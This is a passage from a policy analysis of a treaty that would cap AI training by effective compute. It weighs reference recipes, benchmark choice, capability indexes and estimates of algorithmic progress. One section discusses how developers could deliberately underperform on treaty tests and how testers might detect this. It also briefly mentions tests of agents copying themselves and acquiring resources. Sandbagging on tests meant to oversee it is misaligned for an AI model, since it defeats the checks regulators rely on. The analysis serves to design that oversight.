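Small errors in loss matter because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute. If the reference recipe's rules work well at 10^20 FLOP but badly at 10^24, the reference model will be worse than it should be at the larger scale. Every developer's multiplier then rises and every limit falls, even if no one's algorithms have improved.

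### When the reference stops improving

Freezing the reference recipe also freezes its dataset, which can run out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied training with limited text and unlimited compute. With 200 million tokens, the standard recipe's loss has a floor that larger models and more repetitions of the text do not lower. A recipe with stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting quirks of its training text, got below that floor. No amount of compute would let the standard recipe match it, so its compute multiplier is undefined. The paper instead measured the improvement by how much more data the standard recipe would need, estimating 2.29 times as much to match the regularized recipe and 5.17 times as much to match a further refinement.

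The model clause already bans any model that outperforms the reference model, so an inspector would not need a multiplier to call such a model illegal. But the multiplier is still needed to define the safety margin. "Ten times below the danger level" means that the reference recipe would reach dangerous capability at 10^25 FLOP. If the recipe's curve goes flat at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it never reaches that capability, and the margin is undefined.

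Drafters can work out how much text would prevent this. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, a run of 10^24 FLOP trains a model of 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 5.8 trillion tokens. The dataset in Annex A should be at least that large, even though the treaty would forbid anyone to train on all of it with the reference recipe.

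### What each kind of reference would cost

An old recipe such as the LSTM would be a terrible reference for a treaty, even though much of the literature on algorithmic progress measures from the LSTM era and no company or country has a stake in the result. If the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP, a modern transformer could match the reference model with 8 × 10^20 operations. GPT-3 models began to do arithmetic only at 2 × 10^22, so the reference model would probably fail most tests worth using. To hold modern transformers to 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would have to set the cap at about 2 × 10^28 LSTM operations. At a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, training the reference model would cost around $19 billion. The real cost would be higher, because an LSTM reads its text one token after another and cannot keep thousands of chips busy.

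The name "LSTM" is also ambiguous. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches lower loss than transformers with the same compute. Gundlach's team deliberately excluded such recent variants.

The 2017 transformer is a better old reference, with a curve almost parallel to the modern one, but little of the old recipe would remain by the time it was usable. Drafters would have to replace its dataset with a much larger modern one. They would also have to choose a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, since Kaplan's would bring back the eighteenfold gap at the cap.

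With a recent recipe, the reference model costs about a million dollars, but many downloadable models come with too little information to reproduce their training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited what developers disclosed about pre-training in 41 releases. The 14 it classed as open-source or reproducible all gave access to the training code and enough information to rebuild the data, while the 27 that were merely open-weight gave neither. Two releases from autumn 2026 look like plausible candidates. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, comes with its training and evaluation code and its datasets under permissive licences. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. Its developers released the training code, data mixtures and checkpoints for every major stage up to reinforcement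 learning, which the model clause requires.

A mixture-of-experts reference is also better because its slope should be closer to that of the recipes developers are likely to use. If Tian and colleagues are right, the multiplier for such recipes would grow with compute when measured against a dense reference, so any measurement made below full scale would underestimate the multiplier at full scale.

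An open release documents only the models that its developers trained, so the technical body would have to write and test rules for scaling the recipe to 10^24 FLOP. *ArchSpace* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate such rules can be. It fitted scaling laws for two recent architectures, OLMo3 and Qwen3.5, then used them unchanged to predict the loss of models with about a billion parameters. The Qwen3.5 model trained on roughly 130 tokens per parameter, compared with about 10 in the longest run of that size used in the fit. The predictions missed by about 0.6% for OLMo3 and 1% for Qwen3.5. By the rule of thumb from Qiu and colleagues, that is an error of 12 to 20% in compute, though it would be larger close to the irreducible loss. A tenfold margin can cover an error of that size. But the longer run, for Qwen3.5, used only about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, so the rules would still have to hold over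 three more orders of magnitude.

One track of the public modded-nanogpt benchmark is already a small working example of a frozen reference. It fixes the model and data and counts how many steps an optimizer needs to reach a given loss. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the AdamW baseline takes 5,625 steps and a newer baseline takes 3,325 to reach the same loss, a multiplier of 1.7 in steps.

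Even a recent reference recipe will eventually become outdated. Its training text will contain nothing written after the signing date, so tests that reward newer knowledge would credit later recipes with algorithmic progress they had not made. If a new architecture improves faster with compute, its advantage over the reference recipe will grow with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. Such architectures may be rare. Josephson (2025) writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that nearly all the compute-dependent advances his team could find were the transformer and its derivatives.

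The treaty could instead renew the reference every few years. Each renewal would require training the old and new references to find the exchange rate between them, then converting the cap and the margin. If every conversion is off by 20% in the same direction, the errors compound to a factor of 2.5 after five renewals. The lines for the two references may also have different slopes. Converting the cap and the danger level would then change the ratio between them, and the parties would have to decide whether to keep the old levels or the old margin. They would be negotiating how strict the treaty should be, which effective compute was supposed to let them avoid.

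The best choice seems to be a recent, fully open mixture-of-experts recipe that stays frozen by default. The technical body would train the reference model once, at 10^24 FLOP, and keep its weights. Because the clause compares every new recipe with that model's performance, errors would not accumulate as they do when references replace each other. The recipe would change only in cases the treaty names in advance, such as when tests no longer show it improving at the cap. Even then, the new reference should have to match the stored model on tests that both can take, so that a party cannot move the cap by changing the recipe.

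## Choosing the benchmark

Annex B of the model clause still lists no tests. The choice of tests may matter as much as the choice of reference recipe, because the same technique can have a multiplier below 9 on one test and above 67 on another. Drafters could measure performance by loss on a fixed text, the score on a single benchmark, an index of many benchmarks, or direct tests of dangerous abilities.

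### Loss on a fixed text

Researchers who develop training methods often measure multipliers by loss. Josephson's team, for example, trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. *LeRoPE* (2026), which changes how a transformer encodes word order, reports its gain the same way.

Loss has advantages for a treaty. It falls smoothly, so even small training runs reveal small differences between recipes. Nobody has to grade answers, and there is no perfect score for models to reach, although loss flattens as it approaches the irreducible level.

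The multiplier still depends on how analysts draw the curve. Developers usually train only a few models, sometimes with tenfold gaps in compute between them, and have to interpolate. The true curve lies below a straight line between two such points, so the line overstates how much compute the older method needs, and therefore the multiplier. *LeRoPE* draws its lines against the logarithm of compute, which reduces this error. A treaty that used loss would have to specify the interpolation method.

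Whoever chooses the benchmark would also have to choose its text with care, because the same technique can have very different multipliers on different texts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calculates multipliers for techniques that developers apply after pre-training. One technique lets a model look up similar passages in a database while it predicts the next word. Its multiplier was 8 to 17 on a large sample of web text and 43 on a set of Wikipedia articles, but it made almost no difference on a third collection.

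The larger problem is that loss misses most progress in post-training, including the gains that set OpenAI's o1 apart from GPT-4o.

### How far the multiplier moves between benchmarks

Post-training affects benchmark scores, but the size of the effect depends on the benchmark. It can vary widely, as it did for the older techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined.

| Technique | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier |
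|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | About 2, on two question-answering tests | Over 26, on a set of language tasks |
| Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | 1, on translation | Over 20, on facts, arithmetic and dates |
| Minerva, fine-tuned on scientific papers | 5, on school mathematics | 1,700, on competition mathematics |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 1, on many language tests | Over 3,900, on following instructions |

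The largest numbers deserve little trust. Davidson's team ran no experiments, and the researchers who published the original results may have picked tests on which their techniques did well. The InstructGPT figure comes from human ratings of the same quality that its training optimized. The 1,700 for Minerva comes from extending a straight line through scores, and Davidson's team calls some of these estimates implausible.

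But Minerva's multiplier varies a lot even without the extrapolation. On competition mathematics, the Minerva model with 8 billion parameters beat the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, the model family it came from. That PaLM model had taken about 67 times as much compute to train, so the multiplier was above 67. On school mathematics, the Minerva model with 62 billion parameters did slightly worse than the same PaLM model, which had taken nine times as much compute, so the multiplier was below nine. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, a multiplier of nine would allow about 1.1 × 10^23 training operations, and a multiplier of 67 would allow about 1.5 × 10^22.

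Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, produced a broader gain, but it too depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models as their training compute grew. It then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute. The resulting multiplier was about nine on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Across the science and mathematics tests and the model pairs it examined, Epoch AI's central estimate is about ten, with a range from one to a hundred. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when reasoning at length, had a multiplier four times as large on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed almost no improvement on creative writing or on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken.

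These estimates are rough because the reasoning models also used more compute to answer. For the Claude models, Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to longer reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that the savings in output tokens from one model to the next, on tasks the models can solve, also vary between benchmarks. The model clause limits running-time compute per task, so a recipe that needs fewer tokens on some tests would get a higher multiplier on those tests.

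The most recent comparison, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers many more models, with 809 released between 2022 and 2025. It separates the effect of training compute on scores from the effects of release date and developer, and treats the remaining differences in scores as the efficiency of the individual model. It does this separately for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and for the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

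| Measured on | Gain shared by the whole field, early to late period | Gap between efficient and inefficient models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.5 | 41 |
| MATH, hardest level | 11 | 186 |

The gap in the last column is between the models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, after adjusting for who made them and when. Changing the test moves the field's average by a factor of only 1.5, but it widens the gap between individual models more than fourfold. The effect on the gap is more worrying because a treaty has to assign multipliers to individual recipes. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics.

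### Easy and hard pass marks

Even on a single benchmark, the multiplier depends on the score that both recipes have to reach. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counted the operations that later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet had. AlexNet's final accuracy was 79.1%, and it had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the multiplier would have been 30, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points changes the result by almost a third.

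*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates how fast the compute requirement fell at different pass marks on the same image set, ImageNet. It uses a stricter measure of accuracy, on which AlexNet scores about 63%. The last column below converts the paper's halving times into yearly factors.

| Pass mark | Compute requirement halves every | Implied yearly improvement |
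|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000-fold |

An easy pass mark makes better algorithms look unimportant because an old network can reach it with modest extra compute. A mark near the best modern score makes them look important because an old network might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. The 250,000-fold figure mostly reflects how little the old networks gain from more compute at that level.

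The table also shows that the problem occurs mostly at the highest accuracies. Between 60% and 80%, the yearly factor hardly changes. Hernandez and Brown found something similar when they repeated their analysis at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015. Efficiency doubled every 17 months at that level, compared with 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy.

The pattern is less clear in language models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from December 2025, tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach each score on an index of ten benchmarks. That amount fell about 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45 and about twofold a year for a score of 50. The second figure is based on two models released five weeks apart, so much of the difference is noise, but a treaty's administrators would often have no more data than that on a new recipe.

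The model clause sets its pass mark at whatever score the reference model gets with 10^24 FLOP, so drafters set the pass mark through their choice of test difficulty. A new recipe's multiplier depends on how steeply the reference recipe's score is rising at that point. Mertens and colleagues measure this slope in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score of p, and find that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro. If a new recipe adds 0.5 to the log-odds at every scale on a test with that slope, its multiplier is 10^(0.5/0.79), or 4.3. On a test where tenfold compute adds only 0.2, the same improvement gives a multiplier of 10^(0.5/0.2), or 316.

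The clause requires only that the reference recipe's score be "still rising at 10^24 FLOP", and both of these tests meet that condition. Annex B should instead set a minimum slope. It should also exclude tests on which the reference model scores near zero or near the maximum, where the slope is always shallow. Requiring a score between 20% and 80% would be a reasonable start.

A working cap would make saturation less of a problem than it is today. Hernandez and Brown note that machines took 15 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and only nine months on GLUE, a language benchmark. Benchmarks saturate because models keep improving. Under the treaty, no legal model would outperform the reference model, so a test on which that model scores 50% should stay useful as long as developers obey the cap and the questions stay out of training data.

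### Building a capability index

Combining many tests reduces the influence of any one of them. The best-documented method is behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains it. The method gives each AI model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two: a difficulty and a slope. It then assumes that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

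The function σ is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point, and it depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models were tested on only some of the benchmarks, so the scores fill about a fifth of the full table. The researchers left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because models with scores on several benchmarks connect the benchmarks to one another. The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

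The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. The researchers therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one.

On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 17% and 93% on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. The raw gap is 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 76 on the imaginary benchmark, but both correspond to the same difference in capability. The index can therefore compare two models that have never taken the same test, and it remains usable after an individual benchmark saturates.

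The formula fits fairly well for such a simple one. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average. The capability numbers also track an independent measure, the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete.

### The index as a treaty measure

The parties would have to freeze the index before a treaty could use it. Its numbers are all fitted jointly, so adding a model or benchmark can shift the capability score of every model already on the scale, including the reference model. The parties could prevent this by writing the benchmarks, with their difficulties and slopes, into Annex B. A new model's score would then depend only on its own results. The parties would first have to wait until enough models had taken each test, since the researchers think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models yet do well.

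A frozen index still reduces many skills to one number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different skills. A country whose developers specialized in programming would want a treaty's index to give programming little weight, because a lower score means a lower multiplier and a higher limit on operations.

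The weights are also easy to change by accident. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the same questions get about twice the influence on the index, because each half counts as a full benchmark. The researchers suggest using results on individual questions instead of average scores. Annex B could also fix a total weight for each field, so that adding or splitting tests within a field would not affect the other fields.

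Simpler indexes also have this problem. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses an index that weights ten benchmarks equally, although ten percentage points are much easier to gain on some than on others. That index gives a median improvement of 16-fold a year, while Epoch AI's index, used with nearly the same method, gives about tenfold.

An average can also obscure a large gain in the skill that matters most. Of the 38 benchmarks in the paper, only Cybench is a dedicated test of hacking, so a recipe that greatly improved hacking and nothing else would barely move the index. The parties to the treaty could calculate a multiplier for each field and apply the highest, but this would make the limit very strict for harmless specialist models. Minerva's estimated multipliers on four tests were 5, 5, 67 and 1,700. Their geometric mean is 41, which would allow 2.4 ×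 10^22 operations under the cap, while the highest would allow only 5.9 × 10^20. As a compromise, the parties could use the average for most fields and the highest multiplier for a short list of fields they consider dangerous, such as hacking and AI research.

### Direct tests of dangerous abilities

Measuring only dangerous abilities seems simpler. Such tests come closest to what the treaty is about, and they would catch a narrow technique that a broad index misses. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. The underlying model was unchanged, so its loss would not have reflected the new ability.

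Yet these tests are poorly suited to calculating a multiplier. If the safety margin is as large as the drafters intend, the reference model should fail the tests, and so should a model trained with a hundredth of its compute. If both score zero, their scores can't be used to compare them. Davidson and colleagues cite an early example, a 2023 set of tasks testing whether AI agents could copy themselves and acquire resources. The agents completed the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system, but none completed harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

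Drafters could add easier tasks that use the same skills, so that the reference model scores in the middle of the range. Cybench could supply these tasks for hacking, if it meets the requirements on slope and score. But someone would have to show that progress on the easier tasks predicts progress on the dangerous ones.

As Davidson and colleagues point out, a low score is also only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. They recommend testing with the best enhancements available and leaving a buffer for future ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and treating the danger threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks.

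The full tests of dangerous abilities would therefore work better as an alarm than as part of the multiplier. If a model within its limit on operations began to pass them, the parties would learn that the threshold for danger was lower than they had assumed, whatever the model's effective compute.

### Training to the test and deliberate underperformance

Companies now benefit from high scores, so they have a reason to train on material that resembles popular benchmarks. Test questions also spread across the web and end up in training data by accident. Either one makes recent models look more efficient than they are. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised both points, and its author accepted them as important limitations.

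In a treaty, this kind of error would usually make limits too strict. The reference recipe's dataset is frozen, but later datasets may contain the test questions, which would give later recipes multipliers that are too high. If the questions were already in the reference dataset, the reference model would score too well and everyone's limit would be too high. The technical body can guard against both problems by writing the tests after it freezes the dataset and keeping them secret.

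A treaty gives developers a stronger reason to do badly on the benchmark, because a low score would let them legally do a larger training run. Under the company policies that Larsen criticized, a low score only delayed testing.

A developer could make a model underperform on the test without obvious sabotage, by leaving programming or mathematics out of the training data until afterward or by postponing the last stage of fine-tuning. That stage can take very little compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute of its pre-training, and most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied took less than 1%. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, 0.1% is 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft.

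Testers could respond by fine-tuning the model themselves, with the best methods they know, before they score it. A broad index also makes selective failure easier to notice, because a model that hides its programming ability would score far below the index's prediction only on programming tests. But honest specialization produces the same pattern, as in the Claude and Gemini results. And if a developer held its model back evenly across all the tests, the pattern would not appear.

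## Estimating the multiplier

Once the treaty has a reference recipe and a set of tests, its technical body must then work out how much compute each new recipe saves. Researchers can either train models with old and new recipes and compare the results, or collect data on released models and fit a trend. The experiments below give gains of roughly 1.6-fold to twofold a year, while the trends give gains of threefold to sixtyfold a year.

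### Controlled training runs

In an experiment, researchers train both recipes at several compute budgets. To show each recipe at its best, they try models of several sizes at every budget, with less text for the larger ones, and tune the learning rate. They also repeat runs with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance. The results give each recipe a curve of performance against compute. To find the multiplier at a given budget, researchers divide that budget by the least compute the new recipe needs to match the reference recipe's score there.

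Patel and Han (2026) did this for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year they chose one published model recipe, meaning everything except the data, and one public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and much more carefully filtered. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and drew scaling curves from runs at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, with at least three seeds for each point.

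Because the texts differed, they used loss only to find the best model size for each budget. They compared recipes on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the multiplier from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0 for the change in data and 3.7 for the change in model recipe. A treaty that tracked only architectures and optimizers would therefore have missed most of the progress.

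Both numbers could be quite different at the cap, which is five orders of magnitude higher. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most. A large model has capacity to spare, and strict filtering leaves so little text that a developer would have to train on it many times. Many improvements to model recipes, however, keep very large runs stable, which saves little or no compute in a run of 10^19 FLOP.

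The results also depend on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han were not surprised, because OLMES tests mostly English prose of the kind found on the web. They expect the true uncertainty in the model-recipe multipliers to be larger than their error bars suggest, because they did little tuning beyond the learning rate.

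A much rougher comparison gives a similar rate. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, suggests a breakdown of this 600-fold saving: sixfold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, fivefold from learning algorithms and eightfold from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. But the factors were chosen to fit the total, so the agreement with Patel and Han is weak evidence.

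### Why separate gains do not multiply

Multiplying Patel and Han's 12.0 by their 3.7 gives 44. But when they compared the 2019 model recipe and data with those from 2025, the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

This is surprising because they also report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, adding a fixed number of points for each model recipe and each text collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. But that result covers only one compute budget, and estimating a multiplier requires comparing budgets. A joint multiplier of 44 would mean that the 2025 recipe needed only 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP to match the 2019 recipe at 10^19 FLOP. If newer methods help less in such small runs, the joint multiplier will be lower.

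*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a similar shortfall among changes to the model alone. Gundlach's team changed one component of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer activation function (SwiGLU) gave a multiplier of 1.17, for example, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. The team then reverted four components together to approximate a 2017 transformer.

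| Recipes compared | Product of separate gains | Gain measured together | Product too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2025 model recipes and data | 44 | 15 | 3.0 |
| LSTM and modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| 2017-style and modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |

The last row is the least certain. Its figure of 1.33 comes from the fitted scaling curves, while individual training runs give a gain of 2.7, much closer to the product. For the LSTM, using individual runs lowers the measured gain from 7.9 to 5.9, which makes the shortfall larger.

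Gundlach's team suggests that components designed to work together do badly when someone replaces only one. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates each one's contribution. Some techniques also help only alongside certain other components. The Adam optimizer improves transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

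This makes a treaty table with one multiplier per technique a bad idea. If the reference were the 2017-style transformer, the table would give a modern transformer a multiplier of 3.55 and limit it to 2.8 × 10^23 operations, when its measured multiplier would allow 7.5 × 10^23. That limit is too strict, which is safe, but with a recent reference, which seemed the better choice, the limit could be too loose. A developer could go back to the four old components, claim a multiplier of 1/3.55, and receive a limit of 3.55 × 10^24 operations. Its model would be as good as one trained with the reference recipe and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A tenfold margin would shrink to 3.7 even though the developer had followed the table exactly. The model clause would still forbid the model for outperforming the reference model, but only after it had been trained.

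The technical body should therefore measure whole recipes, as the clause requires. A list of techniques might still help inspectors notice when a recipe has changed enough to need a new measurement, but the body should not use it to calculate the multiplier. Multiplying estimates for separate techniques is tempting, and even Gundlach's paper reaches its total of 75.8 by multiplying its measured 7.9 by published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers.

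### Fitting a trend to published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of MIRI's threefold rate, used statistics instead of new training experiments. It collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their publication dates, numbers of parameters (N), amounts of training text (D) and losses on one of three standard text collections. It started from a scaling law that separates model size from data:

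L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The researchers then assumed that better algorithms work as if they made the model larger and gave it more text. They multiplied the model size N and the amount of data D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, and fitted the growth rates along with the other constants. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If algorithms doubled the effective model size every 12 months and the effective data every 20 months, effective compute would double every 7.5 months.

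The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, effective compute doubles every 6.1 months. Pooling the versions gives a doubling time of 7.5 months, or about threefold growth a year. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 months (more than a hundredfold a year) to 22.5 months (about 1.4-fold a year).

Policy documents can make this result look firmer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of two- to sixfold a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months for *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which implies nearly the same range. After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives a range of 1.5- to 64-fold a year for the same work. A tenfold margin would last at least 15 months if the upper end is sixfold, but might last less than seven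 if it is 64-fold.

The researchers are cautious about extending the trend. Compounding the paper's rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, but they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Versions of the formula in which the gain depends on scale fitted almost as well as the preferred one, so the data could not show whether a recipe has the same multiplier at every scale.

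The formula also treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that algorithmic quality differs between laboratories at any one date, and that laboratories choose how much to scale after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most text, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the text and underestimates progress. If laboratories with better algorithms train on less text, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

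Whitfill has some evidence that the published rate is too high. The exponent for data, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the statistical fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too large. Because this is an exponential growth rate, dividing it by nine reduces a threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year.

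That number is too uncertain to use as a correction. The original paper attributes its low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset, and Whitfill acknowledges that the two results could differ for many reasons. But Mertens and colleagues found that technology specific to individual developers can change the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of 61. An inspector who assigned multipliers by release date would therefore set limits far too high for the most efficient developers.

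### Separating compute from quality

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to avoid this problem by first measuring what extra compute does while the recipe stays the same. It assumes that

capability = k × ln(F) + b,

where capability is a model's score on the index from the previous section, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe.

The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family had four models of different sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. They then subtracted k × ln(F) from the capability of every model with a known amount of training compute to get b. Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same increase from compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168)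 times as much, or about six times. They therefore estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year.

The answer depends heavily on which Llama family supplies k.

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

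(The paper rounds heavily, so recalculating the last row from the printed values gives a higher figure.)

The slope has such a large effect because it enters the calculation twice. Suppose a new model has ten times the compute of an old one and a capability 0.6 higher. With k at 0.20, compute accounts for 0.46 of the improvement. The remaining 0.14 is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.14/0.20), or about 2. With k at 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.28. The remaining 0.32 is larger, and each unit of it also corresponds to a larger increase in compute, so the multiplier is about 15.

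A tenfold raw margin would last 20 months with a fourfold yearly gain and nine months with a twentyfold gain. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Twelve models from one company have an uncomfortable amount of influence on the estimate. A technical body could get a better estimate by training its reference recipe at several compute budgets and measuring the slope itself.

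Using more models does not solve the problem. When the researchers ignored families and estimated k from every model with a known training budget, they got 0.22 and a yearly gain of 2.7. When they fitted compute and release date together, they got a yearly gain of 20, which implies a k of about 0.12. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of the improvement comes from each. Estimating k from compute alone attributes some of the recipes' improvement to compute. Fitting both together avoids that, but the estimate of how much each contributes is then very uncertain.

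The paper's main estimate also excludes models classed as distilled, because their scores partly reflect the compute used to train a teacher model. Including them lowers the estimate only slightly, to fivefold. But companies often don't disclose distillation, so some of the models classed as undistilled may also have had a teacher.

### How quickly others catch up

Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, found a much faster rate of algorithmic progress than MIRI's threefold rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a series of scores on its ten-benchmark index and, for each score, fits a line to the successive records for the least training compute used to reach it. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average using weights Scher chose falls 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. After also considering other studies, Scher estimates that the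 rate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Each line passes through at most eight models, so individual models can greatly affect the results. Leaving out Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which have unusually large training budgets, lowers the weighted average to 44 but leaves the median at 16. The median is more sensitive to the quality of the compute estimates, dropping to 13 with only the most reliable estimates and rising to 70 with all of them.

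Scher also compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, and outperformed it. That corresponds to an efficiency gain of around 40-fold a year. But the newer model wrote out so much reasoning that it cost more to run than its larger predecessor. The model clause's limit on running-time compute would remove some of its advantage.

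A commenter on the post called the method unreliable because small changes to it can greatly alter the answer. Scher and the commenter then made similar forecasts. Scher expected the training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the index to fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026. The commenter expected it to fall about 13-fold, but warned that such a forecast overstates real progress.

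Catching up with a capability is easier than reaching it first, because the leader's models can produce training data for others and their existence shows that the goal is achievable. Scher therefore distinguishes the rate of catch-up progress from the rate of progress at the frontier, which measures how much algorithmic improvements help a developer trying to do something new.

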